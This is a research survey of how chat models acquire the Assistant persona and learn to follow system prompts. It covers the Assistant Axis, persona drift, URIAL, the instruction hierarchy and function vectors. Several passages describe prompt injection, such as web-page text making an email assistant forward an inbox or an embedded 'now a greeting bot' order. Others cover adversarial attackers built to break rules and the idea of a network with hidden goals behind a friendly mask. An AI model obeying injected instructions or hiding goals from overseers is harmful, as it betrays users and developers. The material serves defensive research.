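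The default Assistant was almost at the end of this direction, 0.03 from the end on a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles. On the next nine directions it was much nearer the middle, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the closer end. So the default isn't an average of all the characters a model can play. Across the three models, it was most like roles such as generalist, interpreter and synthesizer. The roles least like it included fool, zealot and narcissist in Gemma and Llama, and poet, leviathan and pirate in Qwen.

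Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant Axis* by a simpler calculation:

v = (average activation of the default Assistant) − (average of the full role-play vectors)

To place a response on the axis, the researchers project its activations h onto v, written ⟨h, v⟩. A high value means the model is close to its default. In the middle layer, the cosine similarity between v and the main direction of variation was above 0.71 in all three models. They recommend computing v directly, because the main direction in another model might represent something else.

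These measurements show only that the activations differ when the responses do. Some of the difference between a pirate's vector and an assistant's may come from the different words they use. Lu and colleagues therefore tested whether the axis affects behavior. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, asked the model questions such as "What is your name?", and added a multiple of v to the activations as it answered.

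Without this steering, the models usually took on the assigned role but kept their own identity. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Llama invented human and nonhuman identities about equally often, whereas Gemma's were more often nonhuman. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful character.

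These results suggest that a system prompt can give the Assistant a new job without replacing its character. Ordinary professional roles often do this, while more distant roles can displace the character. The tests covered only roles, so they don't establish whether a formatting rule, such as a ban on commas, also moves a model away from its default. A short, plain answer could still be in the Assistant's voice.

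### Drift during a conversation

A model can leave its default persona even if nobody assigns it another. Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns with chat models that received no system prompt. They ran 100 conversations each on coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI.

In the coding and writing conversations, the models stayed within their usual range on the axis. In the other two, they moved well away from the Assistant, whichever model played the user. Lu and colleagues call this *persona drift*. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the default. Emotional disclosures, demands for a particular literary voice and pressure to describe inner experience moved them away.

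Much of the drift seems to be a response to the latest message rather than a slow slide. Using about 15,000 user messages per model, the researchers predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis from the content of the message alone. Message content accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved since its previous reply. In one conversation, practical questions brought Qwen back towards the Assistant after a role prompt had moved it away. The history still matters indirectly, because what users write depends on the conversation so far.

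A long conversation can weaken a persona that a developer assigns in a system prompt, as well as the default one. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models lost an assigned role within a few turns as their attention to the prompt declined.

Distance from the default Assistant was also moderately correlated with harmful answers to later questions (r between 0.39 and 0.52). The kind of character still mattered, because the angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

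To keep a model close to its default, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value τ for its position on the axis. They call the method *activation capping*:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v has a length of one. If the minimum is 5 and the current value is 2, the formula adds 3v to the activations. If the value is above 5, nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, capping several layers at once cut harmful responses to role-based prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks. The researchers chose the settings using these same evaluations, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts. They also note that their simulated users may not behave like real ones, and that none of the three models was a frontier or reasoning model.

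### Whether the base model has the same axis

If post-training selects an existing character, the base model should already contain something like the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues tested this with the base version of Gemma 2 27B. They gave it responses the chat version had written in various roles, recorded the base model's activations, and repeated the analysis. The main directions were nearly identical to the chat model's.

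This test is limited because the chat model wrote all the text. It had answered as a pirate when told "You are a pirate" and as an assistant when given the neutral prompts. The base model only had to represent the differences between finished texts, which any good predictor of text should do. The result doesn't show that the base model would have produced those characters from the same system prompts, or that it is more likely to produce one of them than the others.

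In a second test, Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they completed phrases such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". When steered towards the Assistant, the base models mentioned therapists, consultants and friendly traits more often, and a religious purpose less often. In base models, the direction therefore seems to represent helpful people more than an AI. Because the axis came from chat models, the test shows that the direction has a related meaning in base models, but it doesn't show that this is their main way of distinguishing characters.

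*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) avoids this limitation because it takes its directions from the base model. Directions for character traits found early in pretraining still changed the same traits in the finished chat model. Traits were suppressed mostly during preference optimisation. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that a simple classifier could detect emotional content equally well from the activations of base and chat models. Both results support the claim that post-training reuses representations from pretraining.

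A model can represent a character without using it by default. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tried to instil an assistant's values from the first token of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, this model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, and a model with ordinary pretraining scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Most of the gap between the training methods appeared only after post-training tied the values to the assistant. The scores at the end of pretraining are based on the probabilities of fixed answers in plain text, so they can be compared with each other but not with later scores.

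### How the chat template triggers the assistant

Without its chat template, a chat model can behave much like a base model. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting, so nothing marked the next words as the Assistant's. The model treated the line as part of the source code of a programming notebook and continued the code instead of writing a poem.

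Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examined the role of the template by comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Their tool, a *crosscoder*, learns a single dictionary of features that can rebuild the activations of both models. For a text x, feature j has one strength fⱼ(x), but it has a separate direction d in each model:

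h_base(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) × dⱼ,base + b_base

h_chat(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) × dⱼ,chat + b_chat

The b terms are constants. Only a few features may be active at once, which encourages each one to stand for something recognisable. If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its direction in the base model should shrink to nothing. The researchers measured this by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

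Δⱼ = ½ × [1 + (‖dⱼ,chat‖ − ‖dⱼ,base‖) / max(‖dⱼ,chat‖, ‖dⱼ,base‖)]

Equal lengths give 0.5. Lengths of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model give 0.95, and any value above 0.9 counts as chat-only.

An earlier version of the tool overcounted chat-only features. It penalised the length of every direction during training, so it could shrink a weak base-model direction to zero even though the feature was present in the base model. It could also represent one shared concept with different features in the two models. Minder and colleagues removed the penalty and kept only the strongest features in each batch of text, which largely solved both problems.

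Many of the remaining chat-only features had a clear meaning. One responded to questions about the model's own experience and was more than three times as active on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?". Others responded to false statements by the user or to requests that the model should refuse. But 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the special tokens of the chat template.

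To test whether the template tokens affect what the model writes, Minder and colleagues ran the chat model's later layers on the base model's activations, then restored the chat model's own activations at the template tokens only. This brought the predictions at least as close to the real chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the features they compared. Adding that half removed 50% of the difference in predictions over the first nine response tokens they measured, while adding the less specific half removed 6%. The template tokens therefore carry much of what makes the chat model behave as an assistant, although a substantial difference remained.

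The two models also differed more than three times as much at the start of a reply as over the whole reply. This fits the idea that the model settles into a role early and that its later words follow from its first ones.

Most of the study's experiments cover one layer of a small model. The crosscoder also doesn't show whether a chat-only feature is new or whether post-training changed when an old feature becomes active. A feature that seems specific to the Assistant could still have developed from a character in the pretraining text.

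### What a prompt can bring out of a base model

If much of the Assistant is already in the base model, the right prompt should bring it out without further training. The fourteen-conversation prompt that preceded chat models was an early sign of this. Base models also refuse some harmful requests, even though refusal looks like a product of safety training. Three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) refused an average of 48% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests.

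The prompts in this test gave the base models a strong hint by laying out each request as a conversation and labelling the next turn "assistant". With Gemma's official template, which labels that turn "model", the base model mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense. The exact refusal rates therefore matter less than the finding that a few labels can produce refusals at all.

Some base models may also have learned to refuse from earlier chatbots. The pretraining data for Qwen and Gemma could contain conversations with ChatGPT, while LLaMA 1's web data predates ChatGPT. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. For Qwen and Gemma, adding an internal direction associated with refusal made the base model refuse more often, whether the direction came from the base or the chat version. In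 LLaMA 1, the two directions often produced different kinds of refusal. Post-training may have strengthened an existing mechanism in the newer models and changed more in the older one.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) made a broader comparison by checking how highly a base model ranked each token of a chat model's answer, given the question and the answer so far. Across 1,000 questions, the base version of Llama 2 7B gave the chat model's token the highest probability in 77.7% of positions and ranked it in the top three in 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly openings such as "Thank", connecting words such as "However", and warnings. The tokens that stated facts were usually ones both models preferred.

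This comparison makes the models look more alike than they would if each wrote alone, because at every position the base model received the chat model's earlier tokens, including those it would probably not have chosen. In a 200-token answer, the remaining 7.8% amounts to about 16 such tokens. One near the start can be enough to produce an answer where the base model would have written a list of further questions. The comparison therefore shows that a base model continues an assistant's reply well once someone has started it, but not that it would start one itself.

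Lin and colleagues therefore tried to use a prompt to supply the start. Their method, URIAL, places 1,011 tokens before the question, consisting of a description of a helpful and honest assistant and three example answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the answers from 1 to 5. The Llama 2 7B base model averaged 2.90 with a simple template and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the chat model's 4.47. Its safety rating rose from 1.57 to 4.29. With URIAL, the Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B base models scored slightly higher than their chat versions.

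Later tests were less favourable. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) applied URIAL to more models on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored out of 10. The table gives the base model's score with URIAL, followed by the chat model's score.

| Model | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 |
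| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 / 8.29 | 4.65 / 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 |

URIAL won only on the first turn, and only for two models that Lin and colleagues had already tested. The gap between prompting and post-training was much larger for the newer Llama 3 models. The second turn was harder partly because the examples showed only one exchange each. When Zhao and colleagues used two-turn examples, the second-turn score of the Llama 3.1 8B base model rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

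They also found that URIAL contributed less to the results than it seemed to. In the original tests, the models always chose the most probable next token, with a penalty for repetition. With these settings, the Mistral 7B v0.2 base model scored 6.61 with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The chat model's scores barely changed with the sampling method. Post-training seems to keep a model in the assistant's voice even when less probable tokens are drawn, whereas a base model needs careful sampling to do the same.

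URIAL's written rules, the part of it that most resembles a system prompt, made almost no difference to the base model's scores, but adding examples steadily improved its first-turn answers. With only the example answers and not the questions, the model scored 6.94, nearly as high as with the complete examples (6.99).

*In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) found results in Basque similar to those of the later English tests. A base model adapted to Basque averaged 2.98 with no examples and 3.99 with URIAL, while the chat version averaged 4.57. The examples improved the base model's control over the form of its answers more than the quality of their content.

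### Is post-training only superficial?

Lin and colleagues presented their results as support for the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which Zhou and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2023 after fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples. The hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it only "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

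Whether the superficial alignment hypothesis holds depends largely on what counts as a capability. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters have offered very different kinds of evidence, namely that a little training data, a change to a few weights, or a prompt is enough. Some critics, including Lambert (2025), take the hypothesis to mean that performance on a task should level off quickly during post-training. Continued improvement with more data would count against the hypothesis on their reading, but not necessarily on a supporter's.

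The 2026 paper proposes to measure how much information it takes to adapt a base model to a task, and finds that a few kilobytes are often enough. For comparison, the 671-word URIAL prompt takes up roughly four kilobytes. This measure makes the hypothesis more precise, but a small amount of information can have a large effect on behavior. For example, the instruction "answer as a pirate" takes very few bytes and changes every sentence of the response.

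The hypothesis explains tone and format better than difficult reasoning. Lin and colleagues themselves wrote that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need training. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) agrees that much of the difference between base and chat models is in a narrow set of stylistic tokens, but argues from its own experiments that reasoning ability may go deeper. Marks and colleagues cite conflicting results. In one, models struggled to learn new encryption schemes that were rare in the pretraining data, which suggests that post-training mostly brings out existing skills. In another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire abilities from scratch.

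### How much the persona account leaves out

The more a model learns after pretraining, the less likely it is that a character from its pretraining text explains everything it does. Marks and colleagues leave open how complete their account is and describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. Researchers call this a shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated Assistant.

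One position in between is that post-training might teach a model a simple rule for switching personas, for example to whichever one keeps the user talking. The product would then tend to keep users engaged even if none of its personas had that goal, so studying the Assistant alone wouldn't be enough to predict what the product does.

One experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own replies. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message promising Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it liked if a coin landed heads and one it disliked if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, the chat model gave a higher probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model usually gave the two about equal probability.

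This is evidence against the view that post-training changes only the Assistant's character and leaves a chat model otherwise a neutral predictor of text. It doesn't show that the network has hidden goals, because the Assistant's preferences may have spread to the other characters the model writes. Marks and colleagues expect more post-training to allow more behavior that no persona explains. They report no sense that their account became less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but this is only an impression.

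## How models learn to follow system prompts and instructions

Post-training makes the Assistant the default persona, and it also seems to teach the model to follow instructions in the system prompt. Developers train the model on many conversations in which the right reply depends on that prompt. This would explain why one line in a system prompt can make a chat model talk like a pirate.

### How system messages enter the training data

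Models learn from data to follow system prompts, and this learned behavior can fail by accident or under attack. In a study of how robustly models follow system prompts, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) contrast this behavior with the privileges on a computer, which an operating system enforces with fixed rules.

Few developers publish this data, so Mu and colleagues built their own. They collected system prompts that people had written for assistants on OpenAI's GPT Store and on HuggingChat, and kept 1,850 for training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed each prompt's *guardrails*, meaning rules that a reply clearly either follows or breaks. It also wrote about five user messages that fitted the rules and five that conflicted with them. One system prompt describes Carlos, a duck in Baltimore's harbour who may answer only with quacks and descriptions of his actions. The user asks for his name in a message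 that fits the rules, and commands him to speak English in one that conflicts with them. GPT-4o wrote the replies, bringing the training set to 18,497 examples.

The researchers combined these examples with others into a supervised fine-tuning set of about 151,000. The added examples included detailed personas, conversations involving tools and attempts to hijack the assistant. For comparison, they trained the same base models on an equally large set with only generic system prompts, such as a request for long, detailed answers.

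They then applied DPO to pairs of replies. In about 10,000 pairs, the better reply came from GPT-4o and the worse one from Mistral 7B, which broke the rules more often. In another 10,000, the worse reply answered the same user message but followed a different system prompt. Let s be the system prompt, u the user message, y⁺ the better reply and y⁻ the worse one. The DPO loss for a pair is

L(θ) = − log σ( β × [ log p_θ(y⁺ | s, u) / p₀(y⁺ | s, u) − log p_θ(y⁻ | s, u) / p₀(y⁻ | s, u) ] )

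Here p₀ is the frozen copy of the model, β is a constant and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favors y⁺ over y⁻ more strongly than the frozen copy does. When y⁻ is a good answer written for another system prompt, the user message alone isn't enough to determine which reply is better, so the model has to make its reply depend on s to reduce the loss over many such pairs.

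Pretraining teaches a model to use earlier text, but the training data contains few documents in which a paragraph of rules precedes a conversation that follows them exactly. A base model may therefore learn that "Do not use any commas" makes commas slightly less likely, or that the sentence tends to appear in a style guide. Post-training provides thousands of examples in which ignoring such an instruction is an error.

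The table shows the percentage of tests passed by the Llama 3 8B base model after three kinds of training, and by Meta's chat version of it.

| Test | Generic SFT | Better SFT | Better SFT, then DPO | Meta's chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from real assistants | 38.9 | 46.0 | 64.9 | 41.8 |
| The same rules after distracting examples | 21.2 | 24.6 | 66.7 | 53.6 |
| Rules that users try to break | 62.9 | 72.9 | 72.7 | 52.5 |
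| Guarding an access code | 65.7 | 73.1 | 77.1 | 49.7 |
| Precise formatting rules | 52.1 | 59.4 | 77.9 | 64.7 |

The same base model can thus become a more or less obedient chat model, depending on the training data. DPO greatly improved three of the scores but hardly changed the one for rules that users try to break. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it lowered the access-code score from 63.9 to 54.9. The first two rows may overstate the benefit of the new data, because their test prompts come from the same websites as the training prompts, and GPT-4o both wrote the training replies and judged the test replies. However, the researchers kept the 14 test prompts out of the training data, and GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with their own in 94% of the 134 cases they checked.

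The chat template matters too. Mu and colleagues found that the published template for DeepSeek R1 puts the system message at the start of the conversation with no tokens to identify it. They take this as a sign that following system prompts wasn't a priority for DeepSeek. R1 passed only 46.9% of the tests based on real assistants, about the same as the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B chat model (47.3%).

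### Ranking the system prompt above the user

A model at a bank's help desk receives instructions from both the bank and its customers, so it needs a way to decide which take priority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models were giving text from developers, users and websites the same priority. Instructions on a web page could therefore cause an email assistant to forward a user's entire inbox, an attack called *prompt injection*. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, proposed giving system messages the highest priority, followed by user messages and then the output of tools such as web search.

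"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) uses different training data for instructions that fit together and instructions that conflict. When instructions fit together, it splits a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into three smaller instructions and places them at different levels of the hierarchy. It then trains the model to respond to the separated instructions with the reply to the complete request, which teaches the model to combine a developer's instructions with a user's.

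For conflicts, they used a method they call *context ignorance*. If u is a user message that tries to override the system message s, the target reply y comes from a model that never received u:

y ~ p₀( · | s), then training raises log p_θ(y | s, u)

The model received the user's message but learned to reply as if it hadn't, which is the reverse of context distillation. It learned to refuse when no sensible reply was possible without the message.

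Some of the training examples have a fixed task. In one, the task in the system message is to list the main verbs in a text, and the text contains a claim that the model is now a greeting bot and an order to output only a greeting. The correct answer is "are, output", because the model should treat the order as text to analyse. To produce such answers, Wallace and colleagues gave a model an extra warning not to follow instructions in the text, discarded the failed answers, and trained on the rest without the warning.

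A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on this data resisted attacks better than a version without it on all of the main tests, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on types of attack left out of training, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to resist the specific attacks it was trained on. However, it also more often refused or ignored harmless requests that looked like attacks.

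Wallace and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, writing the hierarchy into the system prompt. Their message listed the priorities and told the model to disregard attempts to override them. It protected the model much less than training did, although adding it to the trained model sometimes helped further. Such a message is itself part of the system prompt, so it can't make a model obey system prompts if the model hasn't learned to. They also advised developers to put their instructions in the system message and outside text in the user message, so that the model can tell them apart.

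OpenAI made the ranking part of its public policy. The 2024 edition of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, gave a developer's message precedence over a conflicting user message (Geng, Li and colleagues, *Control Illusion*, 2025). OpenAI later separated its own system messages from those of developers. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, gives the resulting order as system, developer, user, tool.

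They also define obedience mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and Cᵢ the set of responses that would satisfy the instructions from the i-th role in this order. The permitted responses shrink step by step:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Suppose the system message requires English and the developer sets a limit of 100 words. B₂ then contains all English responses of up to 100 words. If the user asks for bullet points, B₃ contains only the responses in B₂ that use bullet points. If the user asks for French, no response in B₂ qualifies, so B₃ is the same as B₂ and the model should ignore the request.

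Taken literally, the formula is too strict for mixed requests. A user who asks for bullet points in French would get neither, because C₃ contains only French lists. Guo and colleagues write that the model should ignore only the conflicting instructions, so the rule works better when applied to one instruction at a time. The formula is also more permissive than the 2024 version in one respect. Wallace and colleagues wanted a car sales bot to decline an unrelated physics question, but under the formula the bot could answer unless its instructions confine it to cars.

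To train this behavior, Guo and colleagues wrote tasks with simple high-priority rules, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN. A second model, the attacker, writes the lower-priority message. It tests drafts on the model being trained and revises them based on which ones make that model break the rule. A short program checks whether each reply follows the rule, and reinforcement learning rewards the replies that do. The rules are easy so that failures reflect the conflict between instructions rather than a lack of skill. Some tasks contain a password that the model is allowed to reveal, so it can't succeed by refusing whenever it sees one.

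The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The score rose from 84% to 95% when system and user messages conflicted, but stayed at 86% when system and developer messages conflicted. The model became slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Its replies beat those of an older model, o1, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%, and a measure of whether users would like its style also fell.

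Other researchers are extending these methods. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels of authority and treats violations at the top as more severe. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) takes two conflicting instructions for processing a text and runs a program for each. The programs' outputs become the two replies in a preference pair, so no language model is needed to generate them.

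### Finding a task inside the network

These training methods show which behavior developers reward, but not what changes inside the network. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) studies this by comparing two prompts for the same task. One pairs Japan with Tokyo, Chile with Santiago, and France with Paris, then asks about Egypt. The other replaces the examples with an instruction to map a country to its capital. Both should produce "Cairo", but the model might work out the task differently in each case.

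They look for *function vectors*, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. A function vector is a list of numbers that makes a model carry out a task when added to its activations. It comes from the model's *attention heads*, small components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

For examples, the procedure starts with prompts that the model answers correctly. The researchers record the output aⱼ of each head j at the last token of each prompt pᵢ, and average it over N prompts:

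āⱼ = (1/N) × Σᵢ aⱼ(pᵢ)

Next they shuffle the answers in the examples, so that Japan might go with Santiago. The altered prompt p̃ no longer makes the task clear. They run the model on p̃, replace the output of a single head with its average from the good prompts, and measure how the probability of the correct answer y changes. This is the head's *causal indirect effect*:

CIE(j | p̃) = f(p̃ | aⱼ := āⱼ)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

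The second term is the probability of y (strictly, of its first token) after the altered prompt, and the first term is the same probability after the replacement. If "Cairo" had a probability of 0.05 and replacing one head's output raised it to 0.20, that head's effect would be 0.15. The researchers pick the 20 heads with the largest effects across all tasks, a set called A. The function vector for a task t is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task:

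v_t = Σ āⱼᵗ, over all heads j in A

Finally, they run the model on a prompt that doesn't explain the task, add v_t to the activations about a third of the way through the network, and check whether the model performs the task.

Davidson and colleagues extended this procedure to instructions. They had a large Llama model write instructions for each task from examples, then kept the five that worked best with the model under study. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they needed another kind of uninformative prompt. They tried three replacements of similar length and probability: random tokens, ordinary Wikipedia text, and instructions for other tasks. The choice made little difference to which heads ranked highest, so they averaged the results.

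### Instructions and examples use mostly different heads

Using the extended method, Davidson and colleagues added an instruction vector to questions that had no instructions or examples, and the best models' accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50% across about 50 tasks. The vectors were much more effective in chat models than in base models.

The models relied on mostly different attention heads for instructions and examples. Of the top 20 heads for each, 7 were shared in the Llama 3.2 3B models and 4 in the Llama 3.1 8B models. This is more overlap than chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average.

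Post-training didn't merge the mechanisms for instructions and examples. The base and chat versions had the same number of heads used for both, and the activity in those heads was no more alike in the chat versions. The main change was that the heads used only for instructions tended to be in earlier layers after post-training, at almost the same depth as the heads for examples.

Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors by choosing heads with one kind of prompt, either instructions or examples, and recording their outputs with the other. Heads chosen for instructions usually made fairly good example vectors, but heads chosen for examples made worse instruction vectors. They suggest that learning from examples is more basic to language models, and that following instructions uses heads that play only a minor role in learning from examples.

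Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which would support the common practice of giving a model both instructions and examples. But for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from adding a larger vector.

To see when the ability develops, the researchers compared saved copies of OLMo 2 7B from each stage of training. Example vectors worked in all of them. Instruction vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference optimisation, but hardly at all after reinforcement learning. This pattern resembles the gains Mu and colleagues obtained from fine-tuning and DPO. Guo and colleagues did teach obedience with reinforcement learning, but their tests involved users who tried to override a rule, while the function-vector tasks involved no conflict.

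In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues took instruction vectors from chat models and added them to the corresponding base models. Three base models then performed nearly as well as their chat versions did with the same vectors, so they could evidently carry out the tasks once given the right signal. Post-training may have mainly improved how models turn the words of an instruction into that signal, which would help explain why a base model reacts less to the same words. The Llama 3.2 base models don't fit this explanation, because the vectors had little effect on them or made them slightly worse.

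The evidence is limited to simple tasks, such as naming a capital, and to models with no more than 8 billion parameters. The instructions were short task descriptions, not the long lists of rules found in many system prompts. The fixed layer at which the researchers added the vectors also worked poorly for some models, especially the Llama 3.1 8B base model, but choosing the best layer for each model did not change the overall pattern. Another method might find a representation common to instructions and examples that function vectors missed.

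### How reliably models obey

Models can fail to follow a system prompt even when nobody challenges it. Mu and colleagues added between one and twenty rules of the form "if this happens, output that" to the system prompt of an adventure game. Models followed the rules reasonably well when there were only a few, but the pass rates of all five tested models approached zero as the number of rules grew. The system prompts the researchers collected had 5.1 guardrails on average.

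In-context examples can also make a model less likely to follow its system prompt. In one test, the conversation contained 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation. The model followed the system prompt less well when the examples were earlier turns of the conversation than when they were all inside one user message. When they were earlier turns, adding more examples made the problem worse. Earlier turns look like the assistant's own past behavior, so they may make the model more likely to continue in the same way.

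One remedy requires no further training. *Classifier-free guidance* runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. For each possible next token v, it calculates

score(v) = log p(v | u) + γ × [ log p(v | s, u) − log p(v | u) ]

where u now stands for the rest of the conversation. With γ = 1, this is the model's normal prediction, and a larger γ increases the influence of s. With guidance, the Llama 3.1 8B chat model passed 78.8% of the tests with distracting examples, up from 61.9%. Mu and colleagues infer that guidance amplifies a mechanism the model already has. They report the best settings for each test, so the typical benefit is probably smaller, and guidance added little to models they had already trained with DPO.

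Models follow the system message less reliably when the user's request directly conflicts with it. Geng and colleagues tested six models from 2024 with pairs of incompatible rules. In one pair, the system message required at least ten sentences, and the user asked for a blog post about Japan in fewer than five. When given one rule at a time, the models complied in 74.8 to 90.8% of cases. When the rules conflicted, they followed the system message on average in 9.6% (Qwen2.5 7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of cases. The larger GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini, at 40.8%.

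Developers don't always mean a rule about length to be absolute, so it may be reasonable for a model to let the user change it. This explains only part of the result, because adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message raised compliance on the simpler prompts only from 47.0% to 63.8% for GPT-4o and from 20.3% to 32.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A system prompt will also seem more effective than it is if it specifies what the model tends to do anyway. When both rules were in the user message and neither had priority, all six models favoured lower case over capitals and more than ten sentences over fewer than five, so some of their apparent obedience reflected these existing tendencies.

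The models could follow a priority if the prompt stated it explicitly. Geng and colleagues labelled the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and stated which one should win. Llama 3.1 70B's compliance rose from 14.2% to 75.8% when this statement was in the system message, and to 79.7% when it was in the user message. For these models, clear wording mattered much more than placement in the system message.

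Newer models do far better on some tests. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which covers 32 models, reports that GPT 5.4 kept to the system rule in 99.2% of conflicts when the user challenged the rule openly and 97.0% when the request was indirect. A Claude Opus model scored 95.5% and 89.2%. Indirect requests seem harder to resist because the model has to notice that an ordinary-looking task would break the rule. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which came from different conflicts.

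The realistic tests by Mu and colleagues allow a closer comparison over time. GPT-4o passed 65.3% of the tests without distracting examples, and the reasoning model o3-mini passed 83.3%. Guo and colleagues later measured 82% for GPT-5-Mini before their training and 89% after it. The two teams ran the tests separately, so small differences between their results mean little.

Progress is less consistent when images are involved. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tests models on system messages together with pictures. Larger models generally did better, but when the user's request conflicted with the system message, size no longer predicted the ranking, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 17.3.

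### How much the wording matters for working code

Following a system prompt doesn't guarantee a better answer. Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, tested this with five system prompts on 230 programming problems in Java and 230 in Python. The prompts ranged from a plain request to write a method to a list of four rules about matching the specification, handling errors, thinking first and covering unusual cases. The researchers ran four chat models in 360 configurations and counted a solution as correct if it passed all the problem's tests.

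Without examples, the system prompt made little difference. When each model gave its single most probable answer, only four of the 32 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant. Three of these were declines for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, whose score in Java fell from 32.6% to as low as 26.5% as the prompt gained more rules. The 32-billion-parameter version improved from 37.4% to 42.6% with one of the longer prompts. Small models may have trouble keeping track of several rules while they write code.

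The system prompt mattered much more when the user message contained three worked examples. With the plain system prompt, using the same three examples for every problem cut the 32-billion-parameter model's Java score from 37.4% to 7.0%. A system prompt with two explicit rules raised it to 29.6%. Examples chosen for their similarity to the problem lowered the score less, to 17.8%, and the same rules raised it to 36.1%. In Python, none of these changes in the system prompt had a significant effect.

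Cheng and Mastropaolo suggest that detailed rules help a model separate useful patterns in the examples from noise. This is plausible, but the prompts weren't designed to test it. Each longer prompt repeated all the rules of the shorter ones, so the results don't show the effect of each rule alone. The study also tested no base models, so it can't show whether post-training caused the sensitivity.

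The examples did much less harm when the model had more attempts. With random sampling and the plain system prompt, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved 37.8% of the Java problems on one attempt without examples, but only 18.3% with the fixed examples. With five attempts, it solved 48.7% without examples and 45.7% with them. The fixed examples made correct solutions much less frequent, but the model could still solve nearly as many problems in five attempts.

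## What in-context examples tell a model

An in-context example carries several kinds of information. Suppose a prompt pairs the review "A joy from start to finish" with the label "positive", and a few more reviews with "positive" or "negative". From this a model could infer that the inputs are film reviews, that the answer should be one of two words, and which word goes with which kind of review. Only the last inference requires the labels to be correct. A model that can already distinguish positive reviews from negative ones may need only the first two.
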